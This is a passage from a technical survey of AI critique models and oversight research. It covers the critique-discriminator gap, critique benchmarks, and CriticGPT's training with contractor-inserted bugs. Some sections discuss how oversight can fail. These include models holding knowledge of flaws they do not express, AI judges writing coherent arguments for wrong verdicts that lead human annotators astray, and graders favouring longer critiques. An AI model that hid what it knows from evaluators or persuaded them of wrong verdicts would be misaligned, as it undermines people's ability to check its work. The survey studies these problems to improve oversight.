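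Some of the positive gap on summaries may come from the discriminator recognizing contractors' writing styles, rather than from flaws that the critic failed to put into words. A discriminator might have learned that a particular contractor's answers tend to contain more flaws. It could then score an answer in that contractor's style as suspect without detecting any flaw for a critic to explain. The quality measurements were also imperfect because they relied on contractors who often missed flaws. If they systematically missed certain kinds of flaw, a critic that pointed out one of these might get no credit.

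### How a critic can beat a discriminator

A negative CD gap arises because only the critic's work is checked, not the discriminator's. This is why a model can seem to explain flaws it cannot detect. On the artificial tasks, a program that had access to the right answer checked the critic's work.

Take a mixed pair again. The critic has to write a critique of both answers. Any error it claims to find in the right answer is false, and the program rejects it. If it identifies a real error in the wrong answer, the program accepts the critique and the right answer wins. If it fails to, nothing separates the two answers and, if chance breaks the tie, the right one still wins half the time. A critic that finds the error in a share r of wrong answers therefore leads to the right choice in this share of mixed pairs:

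c = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2

To reach the 70% of the worked example, a critic needs to find only 40% of the errors. The checker rejects false critiques, so they don't lower the critic's score, and the critic can offer critiques in which it has little confidence. No checker corrects the discriminator when it confidently prefers the wrong answer. On these tasks, then, C measures the critic's recall but not its precision. Saunders and colleagues regard this checking as an advantage of having a human in the loop, and they expect it to matter less as models grow. With a human evaluator, though, the advantage depends on whether she has the time and skill to reject false critiques.

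Replacing the human's judgment with the model's own helpfulness score makes the comparison fairer. Saunders and colleagues suspected that the critic would then fall behind the discriminator on the tasks with a negative gap, but they did not test this. They did try the replacement on summaries, where the results were noisy and the version without a human seemed about as good as the original.

They also tested whether one critique per answer was too few. The best results came when a human read eight critiques of each summary and judged the summary by the most serious valid one. Showing the human only the critique with the highest helpfulness score of the eight worked less well, but better than showing one unselected critique. Even with eight critiques, the human's choices still seemed worse than the discriminator's, so bad luck with a single critique probably does not explain the whole gap.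 When the model chose without a human, having eight critiques did not clearly help.

Using critiques to choose among four summaries consistently worked better than using them to choose between two, but choosing among eight may have worked worse than choosing among four. A likely reason is that a larger set has a greater chance of including a summary with a serious flaw the critic misses, and that summary gets chosen because the flaw went uncriticized.

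The researchers also tested how well the best model could tell honest summaries from deliberately misleading ones, using either its critiqueability score or the helpfulness score of its best critique. Sampling more critiques improved the second method, but it seemed to level off below the first. The researchers suspected that the helpfulness score favored nitpicks over severe flaws. In one sample that fits this explanation, a short summary of the writer Noël Oakeshott's family scored only 0.48 for critiqueability, but the suggestion that it should name her children scored 0.948 for helpfulness. Contractors agreed that the suggestion was helpful, but the summary only had to discuss her family, and leaving out the names did not make it misleading.

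### Bugs that the discriminator missed

McAleese and colleagues returned to the CD gap in an appendix to their 2024 paper on CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. They trained discriminators to predict whether a contractor had inserted a subtle bug into a program. They added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data and adjusted the mixture to get the best possible discriminator. Small models still struggled, while larger ones did better.

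McAleese and colleagues found that in the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Critics should have done badly in these cases if the discriminator's score captured everything the model could detect. More generally, the discriminator's scores did not predict well how critics would perform. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to extract what a model "knows", and they did not investigate the gap further.

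The 54% figure measures recall and does not account for false alarms. A critique of code usually contains several comments, and the contractors who judged whether one of them identified the bug had a description of it. A critic that reported problems in every program would also catch some bugs that a discriminator missed. In addition, the discriminator and the critic were trained separately, whereas in 2022 one model played every role, so some of the disagreement may come from their training.

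Even so, the result undermines the usual reading of the CD gap, in which D is the upper limit and any shortfall in C is something the critic left out. A critic can work through the program in writing, whereas a discriminator that answers with a single probability can't. Saunders and colleagues had already listed this as one reason critics might do better than discriminators. A CD gap of zero could therefore mean that the critic expresses everything the model can detect, or just that the discriminator is poor.

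### Later work measures verdicts more often than critiques

Most later researchers have measured a related quantity to the GD gap, which they call the generation–verification gap. *Mind the Gap* defines it as the improvement in accuracy when a model scores its own answers and keeps only the high-scoring ones. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and scored each answer once. Some of the scoring methods required a written justification, but the researchers used only the score, so the results show how well the models judged answers but not whether their justifications were any good.

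How easy an answer is to check in theory did not determine the size of the gap. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, was right 41.45% of the time, and filtering added only 0.28 percentage points. The researchers had expected this, because a model that lacks a fact has little basis for checking it. They also tested four-by-four sudoku puzzles, because checking a sudoku solution is much easier than finding one. Only the largest models benefited from filtering. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.82% of the puzzles, and filtering added 16.99 points, but the models in its family with seven billion parameters or fewer gained practically nothing.

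*Mind the Gap* reported that the relative gap, which is the gain divided by the room for improvement, grew with training compute. The absolute gap showed no similar trend.

But the relative gap can grow without any improvement in checking. In the worked example above, the discriminator raises accuracy by 14.4 points out of a possible 40 with the weaker generator, or 36% of the room for improvement. With the better generator it adds 5.4 points out of 10, or 54%, although it is just as good at judging mixed pairs in both cases. The same happens with filtering if the rates at which a model accepts right and wrong answers stay fixed. Some of the reported growth may therefore come from better generators. The researchers got cleaner evidence by holding one role fixed. The gap grew with a larger verifier (the model that does the checking) and the same generator, and shrank with a larger generator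 and the same verifier. The second result fits the 2022 finding that larger models' answers were harder to criticize.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured this second effect in more detail. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each verifier worked through a solution in writing, then judged it correct or incorrect. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weak generators often contained contradictions or other obvious errors. Strong generators tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

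The verifiers' own ability helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where it correlated closely with their accuracy. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. When they wrongly rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of cases. When the generator was strong, GPT-4o was little better than a verifier with seven billion parameters.

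Zhou and colleagues graded only the verdicts, and McAleese and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat the 17% as an estimate of how often a critic would find a real flaw in a strong model's wrong solution. A verifier may accept a solution after a brief check, while a critic that has to name a problem keeps looking for one. Whether this makes critics more useful than verifiers on such solutions depends on how many false complaints they also produce, which a study of verdicts cannot measure.

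In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue that researchers have used one name for at least three different gaps. Checking a calculation may take less computation than performing it. Recognizing a fact may require less exposure to it than recalling it does. People and models can also recognize good writing that they could not produce. There is no reason to expect these gaps to change in the same way as models grow.

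To study this gap for factual knowledge, the researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge a statement of a fact before they could produce it, and the gap closed with further training in all but one small model. Larger models usually went through this first stage faster. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to recall the first set sooner than the ability to recognize it.

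Davidson and colleagues found a similar sequence in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3. They asked about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, listed here from most to least widely reported. With too little coverage, the models could neither recall nor recognize a figure. With more, they could recognize it but not recall it, and with still more they could do both. The factual gap therefore opens and then closes as a model sees more of the relevant data. A single near-zero measurement, such as the one for trivia in *Mind the Gap*, can't show whether a model has seen too little data to do either or enough to do both. The tests also differed in that Davidson and colleagues supplied the false figures, whereas in *Mind the Gap* the models had to reject their own recent errors.

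These experiments also scored only verdicts, but they suggest how a CD gap can arise for facts. A model may recognize that a share price is wrong without being able to recall the right one. It can't supply the correction, but it can tell an evaluator to look up the price, which is useful if the evaluator has a reliable source. The models' handling of changed facts is more worrying. After learning a new answer, they stopped producing the old one but still accepted it as correct when asked. A critic with this weakness could approve an outdated statement that it would no longer generate.

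### Scoring the reasons as well as the verdict

To measure critiques, researchers have to grade what the model wrote. Shao and colleagues did this in training, using a second model to check the problems their verifier reported. Some benchmarks instead count a critique as good whenever its verdict on the solution is right. *RealCritic* (2025) points out that CriticBench (2024) did this, and gives an example in which a poor critique passed.

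*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares how accurately models choose between answers with how well they explain their choices. The researchers measured how closely the models' explanations matched the key reasons that people had given. Models that chose with similar accuracy could differ greatly on this measure. OpenAI's o3-mini chose about as accurately as the model the researchers compared it with, but its agreement with human reasons was almost 50% lower. Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on choices but did substantially worse on reasons.

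Among models with similar verdicts, the most advanced ones gave reasons closer to people's. This is the best evidence in these later studies that the ability to explain a judgment improves with general capability, even where the judgment does not. It is weaker evidence that the CD gap is closing. A valid reason that no human had thought of would not count as agreement, though critics are meant to find such reasons. The study also compares finished products that differ in both training and size. It does not repeat the 2022 measurement, in which the same model chose answers first by score and then by critique, at several levels of capability.

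Reading a model's explanation may not help an evaluator notice that its verdict is wrong. McAleese and colleagues' critics often found bugs in code that a discriminator had called sound, which suggests that explanations could expose such errors. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), however, the reasons AI judges gave for wrong verdicts were coherent arguments for those verdicts. When human annotators tried to infer the verdict from the reasons alone, they inferred the judge's wrong verdict in 87% of cases and the correct one in only 2%.

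The two results are compatible because the same judge produced both the explanations and the verdicts in *PRIMEAPE*, whereas the critics for code were separate models whose only job was to find problems. This is a reason for developers to ask for critiques on their own rather than as justifications for a score. Evaluators also can't assume that a wrong verdict will come with muddled reasoning.

Models' internal activity provides some evidence that they contain information they do not express. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that write out their thinking before answering. When the researchers inserted an error into this thinking, the models could often recover and give the right answer, but they almost never recovered from their own errors. The best recovery rate for their own errors was 1.9%, for a model with eight billion parameters on school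 mathematics problems, and every other rate was below 1%. A simple linear test on the models' internal activity could also separate runs with an inserted error from correct runs.

If the same internal signal also marks a model's own errors, the model contains information about flaws that its text leaves out, which is what the CD gap was meant to detect. But the test compared correct runs with runs that the researchers had altered, so it may partly detect the alteration itself. Another possible explanation for the low recovery rates is that the model has no hidden knowledge and cannot detect its own mistakes. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well critics find errors in reasoning about sound recordings, gives some support to this second explanation. Most models, including some of the strongest critics, did worse on their own reasoning than on other models', and the researchers suggest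 that a model may bring the same flawed assumptions to both reasoning and critiquing. Better training in writing critiques could bring out a hidden signal, but it would help much less with errors that the model does not detect. A critic built on a different model might help more with those.

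## Benchmarks of critique ability, 2023 to 2026

Researchers use benchmarks to compare critics from different developers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and answers with known flaws, plus a rule for scoring what a model writes about them. The score can be based on the critic's verdict on whether the answer is right, where it locates the error, how it explains the error, or the corrected answer that results from its critique.

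### One wrong answer, four possible scores

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, give a school problem as an example. Heather buys two packs of razors. Each pack holds four razors and costs $4, the second pack is free, and she has a $2 coupon. How many cents does each razor cost? PaLM 2, a Google model, answered in three steps:

1. Two packs of four make 8 razors.
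2. She paid 2 × $4 − $2 = $6.
3. $6 / 8 = $0.75, so each razor costs 75 cents.

Step 2 charges her for the free pack. She really paid $2, or 25 cents per razor. Here are four invented critiques of the answer:

| Critique | Verdict | Location | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong. Step 1 should give 4 razors, because the free pack doesn't count." | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
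| "Wrong. In step 2, the coupon applies to each pack, so each razor costs 50 cents." | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| "Wrong. In step 2, she pays for only one pack, so each razor costs 50 cents." | right | right | right | wrong |
| "Wrong. In step 2, she pays for only one pack, less $2, so each razor costs 25 cents." | right | right | right | right |

A benchmark that scores only verdicts would give all four critiques full marks. But an evaluator who read the first would check step 1, find nothing wrong with it, and perhaps conclude that the answer was sound. The third would help her despite its bad arithmetic, because she would know which mistake to look for. It would fail if the benchmark instead scored each critique by the correction a model made after reading it. That method can also overrate critiques, since the model may ignore the critique and solve the problem again.

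Verdicts are also easy to guess, since a coin toss gets 50% of them right if half the answers are wrong. The location of the first error is much harder to guess. On *AudioProcessBench*, random guesses at the first wrong step scored 2.6 out of 100.

### The first benchmarks scored verdicts

Luo and colleagues defined critique ability as "the capacity to identify flaws in model responses to queries". They collected 780,000 answers that PaLM 2 models of several sizes gave to school mathematics problems, programming tasks and questions that invite common misconceptions. They kept about 3,000, favoring questions that the models sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly. They also chose wrong answers that were likely to fool a critic, such as the most common wrong answer or a program that passed most of its tests.

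The critics analyzed each answer before giving a verdict, but the researchers scored only the verdict, arguing that sound reasoning and right conclusions usually go together. Small and medium-sized models did about as well as guessing. The largest PaLM 2 model clearly beat chance on mathematics and misconceptions. It scored 54.14% on programs, about what a critic would get by knowing whether 8% of the answers were right and guessing on the rest.

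The researchers took this as evidence that critique is an emergent ability, meaning it appears only in sufficiently large models. Their choice of test items may have made the threshold sharper, because they had removed the easy questions and obvious errors, where smaller models had the best chance of doing well.

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, tested 17 models on 3,800 answers to questions from 15 existing datasets. (Luo and colleagues had given their own benchmark the same name, so the two are easy to confuse.) They scored verdicts with F1, which combines precision P and recall R, counted here over wrong answers instead of individual flaws:

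F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Random guessing gives an F1 of 50.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. Models with more than 13 billion parameters scored higher, so the researchers concluded that these models had some critique ability. Mistral-7B, with seven billion parameters, also scored higher than random guessing.

Random guessing is a weak baseline on this test. Because 51.63% of the answers were wrong, a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 68.1. When the prompt included worked examples, most of the models that beat random guessing still scored below 68.1. Only GPT-4 scored higher, with 86.0, while GPT-3.5 scored 59.9.

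F1 also depended on how often a model marked answers as wrong. Vicuna-13B marked 22.04% of the answers as wrong when asked only for a verdict, but 4.8% when asked to reason first, and its F1 fell from 41.0 to 11.8. Asking for reasoning also lowered the average F1 across models, though it helped a few.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they used the verdict as a stand-in for the critique, because human grading was expensive and they did not trust GPT-4 to grade without errors or bias. *CriticBench* therefore can't show a CD gap, because it scores only the model's verdict on an answer, even when the model also writes a critique.

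They did score corrections. GPT-4's revised answers were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the original answers. But GPT-4 was right 74.3% of the time when it answered the questions from scratch, so the improvement isn't evidence that its critiques were good.

### Grading the text of a critique

*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) graded the critiques that 35 models wrote on nine tasks, including translation, summarization, chat, mathematics and code. GPT-4 drafted a reference critique of each answer, and people revised it. GPT-4 then graded the models' critiques from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. Its grades for critiques correlated with human grades at 0.66 when it had the references and 0.47 when it did not, compared with 0.79 for the average human grader.

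The references clearly improved the grading, but they also gave GPT-4 an advantage because it had drafted them. GPT-4 also did the grading. Its own critiques of single answers scored 7.84, while those of the next-best model in the main results scored 6.03. GPT-4 may well have been the best critic even without these advantages.

Larger models wrote higher-scoring critiques. Critiques averaged 3.19 on mathematics and code and 4.92 on the other tasks. Good answers were harder to criticize than poor ones. About 75% of the errors in poor answers were obvious, while about 48% of those in good answers were subtle, meaning hard to spot even if they were easy to fix.

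Lan and colleagues also had models revise answers to mathematics and programming tasks with different kinds of help:

| Help with the revision | Revised answers that were right |
|---|---|
| No critique | 14.4% |
| The model's own critique | 13.0% |
| Human-revised reference critique | 43.7% |

On average, then, a model's own critiques led to slightly worse results on these tasks than no critique, though they helped a little on translation, chat and similar tasks. The gain from the reference critiques is probably larger than a good critic could provide, because GPT-4 had seen the right answers when it drafted those critiques, and some may have revealed the solution.

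*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied similar methods to models that work with images as well as text. The benchmark contains 4,471 answers from over 500 kinds of task. GPT-4o wrote the reference critiques with access to the right answers, and GPT-4.1 graded the critics' text against these references. The researchers scored the critics' verdicts separately.

Within a model family, larger models generally gave more accurate verdicts. The researchers found critique ability weak below about 30 billion parameters and suggested that this might be a threshold. It is a rough threshold at best, because Qwen2.5-VL with seven billion parameters got 77.7% of verdicts right, while Llama 4 Maverick, which the researchers put in the larger group, got 76.8%.

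The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 8.22 for the text of its critiques and the 72-billion version only 6.91, although their verdicts were almost equally accurate. The smaller model wrote longer critiques, and GPT-4.1 tended to grade longer critiques higher. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but an evaluator with little time might still prefer the shorter critiques. OpenAI's o4-mini had the most accurate verdicts, at 90.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest grade for its text.

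To check whether the graders favored OpenAI's models, Zeng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write references and Claude Sonnet 4 grade the critiques. The ranking of five models barely changed, so favoritism probably does not explain the main results. The check is weaker evidence against a length bias, because different model graders may all favor long critiques.

### Errors that experts have marked

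*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language with a grammar based on logic. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or identified specific errors in its reasoning. These annotations give a grader a more reliable reference for judging a critique than another model's opinion.

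Leading models differed considerably in how well they criticized these solutions. The researchers suggest using this variation in oversight experiments, where a model that does poorly on a dataset would stand in for a human judging a more capable model. This would be cheaper than recruiting people, but a weak model and a person without expertise may be fooled by different things.

*SciReview* (2026) applies a similar approach to scientific writing. Experts write a research text, and a specialist inserts a few plausible conceptual errors and explains each one. The rules exclude mistakes that a critic could find just by looking up a fact. Finding these errors is closer to a scientific reviewer's work than judging a final answer is, and the specialist's explanations make it possible to check whether a critic objected for the right reason.

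*AudioProcessBench* marks errors in individual reasoning steps. It contains 3,872 pieces of reasoning about sound recordings, with about six steps each, and 41% of the steps are wrong. Two models labeled the steps, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed and a sample of those where they agreed.

Benchmarks that test whether critics can locate errors need a rule for steps that carry over an earlier mistake. In the razor problem, step 3 divides correctly but uses the wrong $6 from step 2. Under the rules of *AudioProcessBench*, step 3 would probably count as wrong too, because it builds on an earlier error. A separate score for finding the first wrong step avoids this problem. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of 11 critics, scored 63.5 for first errors and 74.8 for all errors, compared with 44.2 for random guessing on all errors.

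Finding wrong steps helped only modestly in choosing the right answer. Using Gemini 3 Flash's judgments of the steps to choose among several answers to a question gave the right one 59.4% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a random choice.

### Critics and their own mistakes

*AudioProcessBench* also found that most models were weak at critiquing their own reasoning. This weakness was greatest for Qwen3-Omni-30B and Step-Audio-R1, the strongest critics among the open models. But these two were also among the better models at answering the questions, so their remaining errors may have been hard for any critic to find.

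Comparing critics on the same answers is fairer, because differences in difficulty cannot explain the results. Lin and colleagues did this and found that some weaker models judged a stronger model's answers about as well as the stronger model did, or better. This is a good reason to try a second model as a critic, even a less capable one.

The weakness seems to depend on the cause of the mistake. Luo and colleagues found that larger PaLM 2 models were better at judging their own answers to mathematics problems. On questions about common misconceptions, models of every size did about as well as guessing. They argue that a model can catch a calculation error by rechecking its work, but a model that has learned a misconception will rely on it again when checking its answer.

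### Evidence that a limited checker can confirm

Expert labels become hard to obtain once the questions are too difficult for the experts. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, designed a test that needs no answer key. A critique must come with a witness w, a piece of evidence such as a counterexample or a false step, which someone can check by reading a short part of the answer. For a question q, an answer a and a checker with a limited budget B of time or effort, a critique is valid only if:

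check(w; q, a, B) = upheld

A true objection does not count if the checker cannot confirm it within the budget. An answer counts as correct if no critic produces a valid critique of it. Critics can also object that an answer leaves out too much for anyone to check, which stops a model from winning with obscure proofs.

The researchers tried this with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and other leading models of late 2025. Each model wrote one question and its answer in each of 44 fields of mathematics. A question stayed in the test only if no other model could refute the author's answer or show that the question was flawed. The other seven models then answered it, and its author looked for errors in their answers. Author and answerer could debate an objection for up to five turns each before the remaining models voted on it. If the vote was not unanimous, people with a master's degree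 or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. They could use any tool, including language models, and spent about 90 hours in total.

Marro and colleagues measured the critics' accuracy by comparing their judgments with those of a newer model, GPT-5.4, rather than with known correct judgments. Critics agreed with GPT-5.4 88% to 96% of the time, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16% for the worst model to 99% for the best. They conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the models mostly criticized answers to questions they had written themselves, and weaker models are likely to have written easier questions.

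The test also supports the idea that checking a claimed flaw is easier than finding one. When GPT-3.5 settled the disputes instead of people, the models' ranking stayed almost the same, even though GPT-3.5 was by far the worst at answering the questions. But the eight models differed so much in ability that GPT-3.5 could have misjudged a fair number of critiques without changing their ranking much.

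The critics missed some wrong answers. GPT-5.4 compared 3,779 pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question and judged 4.23% of the pairs contradictory, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate of contradiction was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5 and no more than 0.4% for pairs from the leading models. The real share of missed errors may be higher, because two models can make the same mistake.

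The ranking itself does not isolate critique ability. The researchers estimated the probability that an answer survives as:

P(survives) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the answering model's strength, α is the question author's strength, and δ is whatever else makes the question hard or easy. α combines skill at writing hard questions and skill at finding errors. The researchers considered separating the two skills but decided they couldn't, since an answer may survive either because the question was easy or because the critic missed an error.

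### Do scores rise with size and release date?

Within a model family, larger models usually score higher on the same test, but there are exceptions on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark and measure | Model family (billions of parameters) | Scores, smallest model first |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, verdicts (F1) | Llama 2 (7, 13, 70) | 41.3, 32.5, 52.5 |
| Lan and colleagues, text graded by GPT-4 | Llama 2 Chat (7, 13, 70) | 3.44, 3.70, 4.12 |
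| Lan and colleagues, text graded by GPT-4 | Qwen Chat (7, 14, 72) | 4.05, 4.81, 5.57 |
| Zeng and colleagues, verdicts (% right) | Gemma 3 (4, 12, 27) | 54.6, 74.2, 78.3 |
| Zeng and colleagues, text graded by GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-VL (7, 32, 72) | 4.77, 8.22, 6.91 |
| *AudioProcessBench*, overall | Qwen2.5-Omni (3, 7) | 46.4, 42.1 |

There is less evidence about how critique ability varies with release date, because most published results come from a single round of testing on each benchmark. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 on both 2024 benchmarks. On *AudioProcessBench*, newer models generally beat older ones, but Google's Gemma 4 was hardly better than the earlier Gemma 3n. With worked examples in the prompt, the smaller version's score fell from 45.6 to 43.6 and the larger version's rose from 49.7 to 50.5. Without them, the larger Gemma 4 scored 38.1 and its predecessor 44.5, so which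 generation of the larger model scored higher depended on the prompt.

Scores from different years can't be joined into one trend, since the benchmarks use different answers, measures and graders. Even on an unchanged test, the way researchers chose the items can create an apparent improvement. *SciReview* sets the difficulty of its errors by trying them on several leading models. If it keeps the errors those models miss, they will score badly because of that selection, and a later model may do better simply because it wasn't used to select the errors.

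### What a score leaves out about the evaluator

A critic's score also doesn't show which flaws a person would have found without it. Suppose an evaluator working alone finds 60 of the 100 flaws in a set of answers. Two critics also find 60 each, so a benchmark that measures recall would give them the same score. The first critic finds the same 60 flaws as the evaluator, so it adds nothing. The second finds 20 of those and all 40 that she missed, so with its help she could find all 100.

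Even the second critic helps only if the evaluator recognizes its valid critiques and rejects its false ones. Marro and colleagues had people settle disputes by checking individual critiques, and used those decisions to rank the models. They did not compare how accurately those people judged whole answers with and without critiques.

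## CriticGPT in 2024: a critic trained for code review

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for RLHF. CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, reads a question and the program ChatGPT wrote in reply, then quotes the lines it criticizes and comments on each. McAleese and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, whereas the summary critics of 2022 were trained only to imitate people's critiques.

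McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because people can establish whether a reported bug is real and important more easily than they can settle a complaint about a conversation. In one example, a function should open files only if they are in the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's full path starts with the characters `/safedir`. CriticGPT's critique was that a user could get around this by giving another folder a similar name. A file in `/safedir2` would pass the check, and an evaluator can confirm this by comparing the two names. The critique also listed as a problem that the program opens files only for reading, although the user had not asked to write to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic caught the security hole but overstated its other points.

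### Why contractors inserted bugs

The method has five steps:

1. A contractor edits a program that ChatGPT wrote so that it contains a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review.
2. Models write several critiques of the altered program, and the same contractor rates them.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
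5. When someone uses the critic, a search generates 28 samples and picks one that balances length against the reward model's score.

The researchers call the first step tampering, and illustrate it with a function that should make a list of *n* empty lists. The contractor changes the correct code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, to `[[]] * n`, which looks like a shorter way of writing the same thing. But the new code repeats a single list *n* times, so adding an item to one of the lists adds it to all of them. A critique that explains this has caught the bug, while a complaint that the function's name is not very descriptive is a nitpick.

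Without a known bug to check critiques against, a rater may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, or may not notice that a critique missed something serious. This is the same problem the critic is meant to solve, and it may leave her preference dependent on style. Many ordinary answers also have no severe flaw, so critiques of them teach a critic little.

The contractors' ratings support this reasoning. When two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of an ordinary low-rated program, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed significantly more often when the program had an inserted bug and they could read a description of it. They also agreed more about whether a critique had caught that bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained without the altered programs did much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring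 bugs, although GPT-4 rather than people graded this comparison.

Contractors could use a critic while they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and the research team to find. The researchers updated the contractors' critic twice during data collection, so contractors tested later bugs against a better version.

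### From ratings to a trained critic

After inserting a bug, the contractor compared four critiques side by side, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or a hallucinated bug. Contractors tended to rate their own critiques higher than independent raters did, but they occasionally judged a model's critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own.

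The researchers asked separate questions because a single rating does not distinguish between kinds of critique. One critique may describe a serious bug correctly but also make a false claim, while another makes two minor complaints that are both true. The first is arguably more useful despite the false claim. However, the reward model learned only the overall rating. The training penalty for a false claim therefore depended on how contractors weighed it against a missed bug. They were instructed to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

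CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, but CriticGPT received less training afterward. After reinforcement learning, it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also be less comprehensive on naturally occurring bugs. The researchers added the search partly to recover some of that lost recall.

### Trading length against reward

Because longer critiques catch more bugs but also make more false claims, McAleese and colleagues wanted to be able to set the balance without retraining the critic. Their search, which they call Force Sampling Beam Search, gives each candidate critique this score:

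score = reward + λ × number of quoted passages

The reward comes from the reward model, and λ sets how much the search favors longer critiques. As an invented example, suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward of 1.0, while another quotes five and has a reward of 0.7. If λ is 0.05, the scores are 1.10 and 0.95, so the search picks the shorter critique. If λ is 0.2, the scores are 1.4 and 1.7, so it picks the longer one.

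The search gets longer candidates by forcing the critic to open another quotation and comment on something else. The critic first writes four samples. The search then keeps the best two, and the critic writes four continuations of each. This step is done three times, for a total of 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 samples.

The researchers tried four values of λ. For most of their results they used a middle value, which produced critiques with an average of four quoted passages. A similar search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became very precise. So searching with a good reward model doesn't fully make up for a lack of critic training in the model that writes the critiques.

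The search lets a developer choose how many false claims to accept, but it doesn't determine the right number. Finding that number would have required a separate round of assisted RLHF for each setting, which was too expensive.

### Inserted bugs: critics against paid reviewers

For the first test, the researchers set aside some of the altered programs. To get human critiques for comparison, they hired reviewers from the pool of contractors who help train ChatGPT. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. They could run the code, consult manuals, or decline a task, though they declined only 4% of tasks.

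Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT, which was only prompted for a critique, caught substantially more inserted bugs than the human reviewers did. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing their source and preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

McAleese and colleagues read through the human critiques and thought they had done worse mainly because reviewers working alone made fewer comments. Some reviewers also lacked knowledge the task needed, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot. The researchers think it is surely possible to find people who would outperform the models. They compared the models only with typical paid reviewers, but those are the people whose ratings are used in training.

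CriticGPT had an advantage on the test because it had trained on bugs of the same kind. However, contractors had tried to insert bugs that a critic would miss, which made the test harder for it. A bug still qualified even if a critic caught it in two of three attempts, so the set was not necessarily especially hard for models.

The researchers also compared the benefit of critic training with that of a larger model. They trained critics from models whose pre-training had used between one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the full amount. Larger models missed fewer inserted bugs, and the trained critics missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT-style models did. The researchers extended the trend for the ChatGPT-style models and estimated that these would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match the trained critic. The trained critic in this comparison did not use the search.

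McAleese and colleagues call this extrapolation naive. It assumes that the trend would continue well beyond the largest model they tested. It also applies only to inserted bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, the critic without the search had no clear lead in recall, so there was no advantage to express as extra compute. Still, training greatly improved critics on inserted bugs without a larger base model, and a forecast based only on the growth of pre-training compute would leave out such gains.

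### Bugs that ChatGPT made by itself

The second test used programs from ordinary ChatGPT rating work. The original rater had given each program a low score and described a clear problem with it. These bugs were less severe on average than the inserted ones. People also found them more easily, which is unsurprising because a rater had already found each one.

| Comparison on naturally occurring bugs | How often raters preferred the first | 69% confidence interval |
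|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT against a contractor alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval extends about one standard error in each direction. Even with intervals twice as wide, all three figures would be clearly above 50%.

OpenAI's public announcement of CriticGPT, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says that people with its help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not how often assisted contractors reached a more accurate verdict. In the test on competition problems, critiques did not significantly improve the accuracy of contractors' verdicts.

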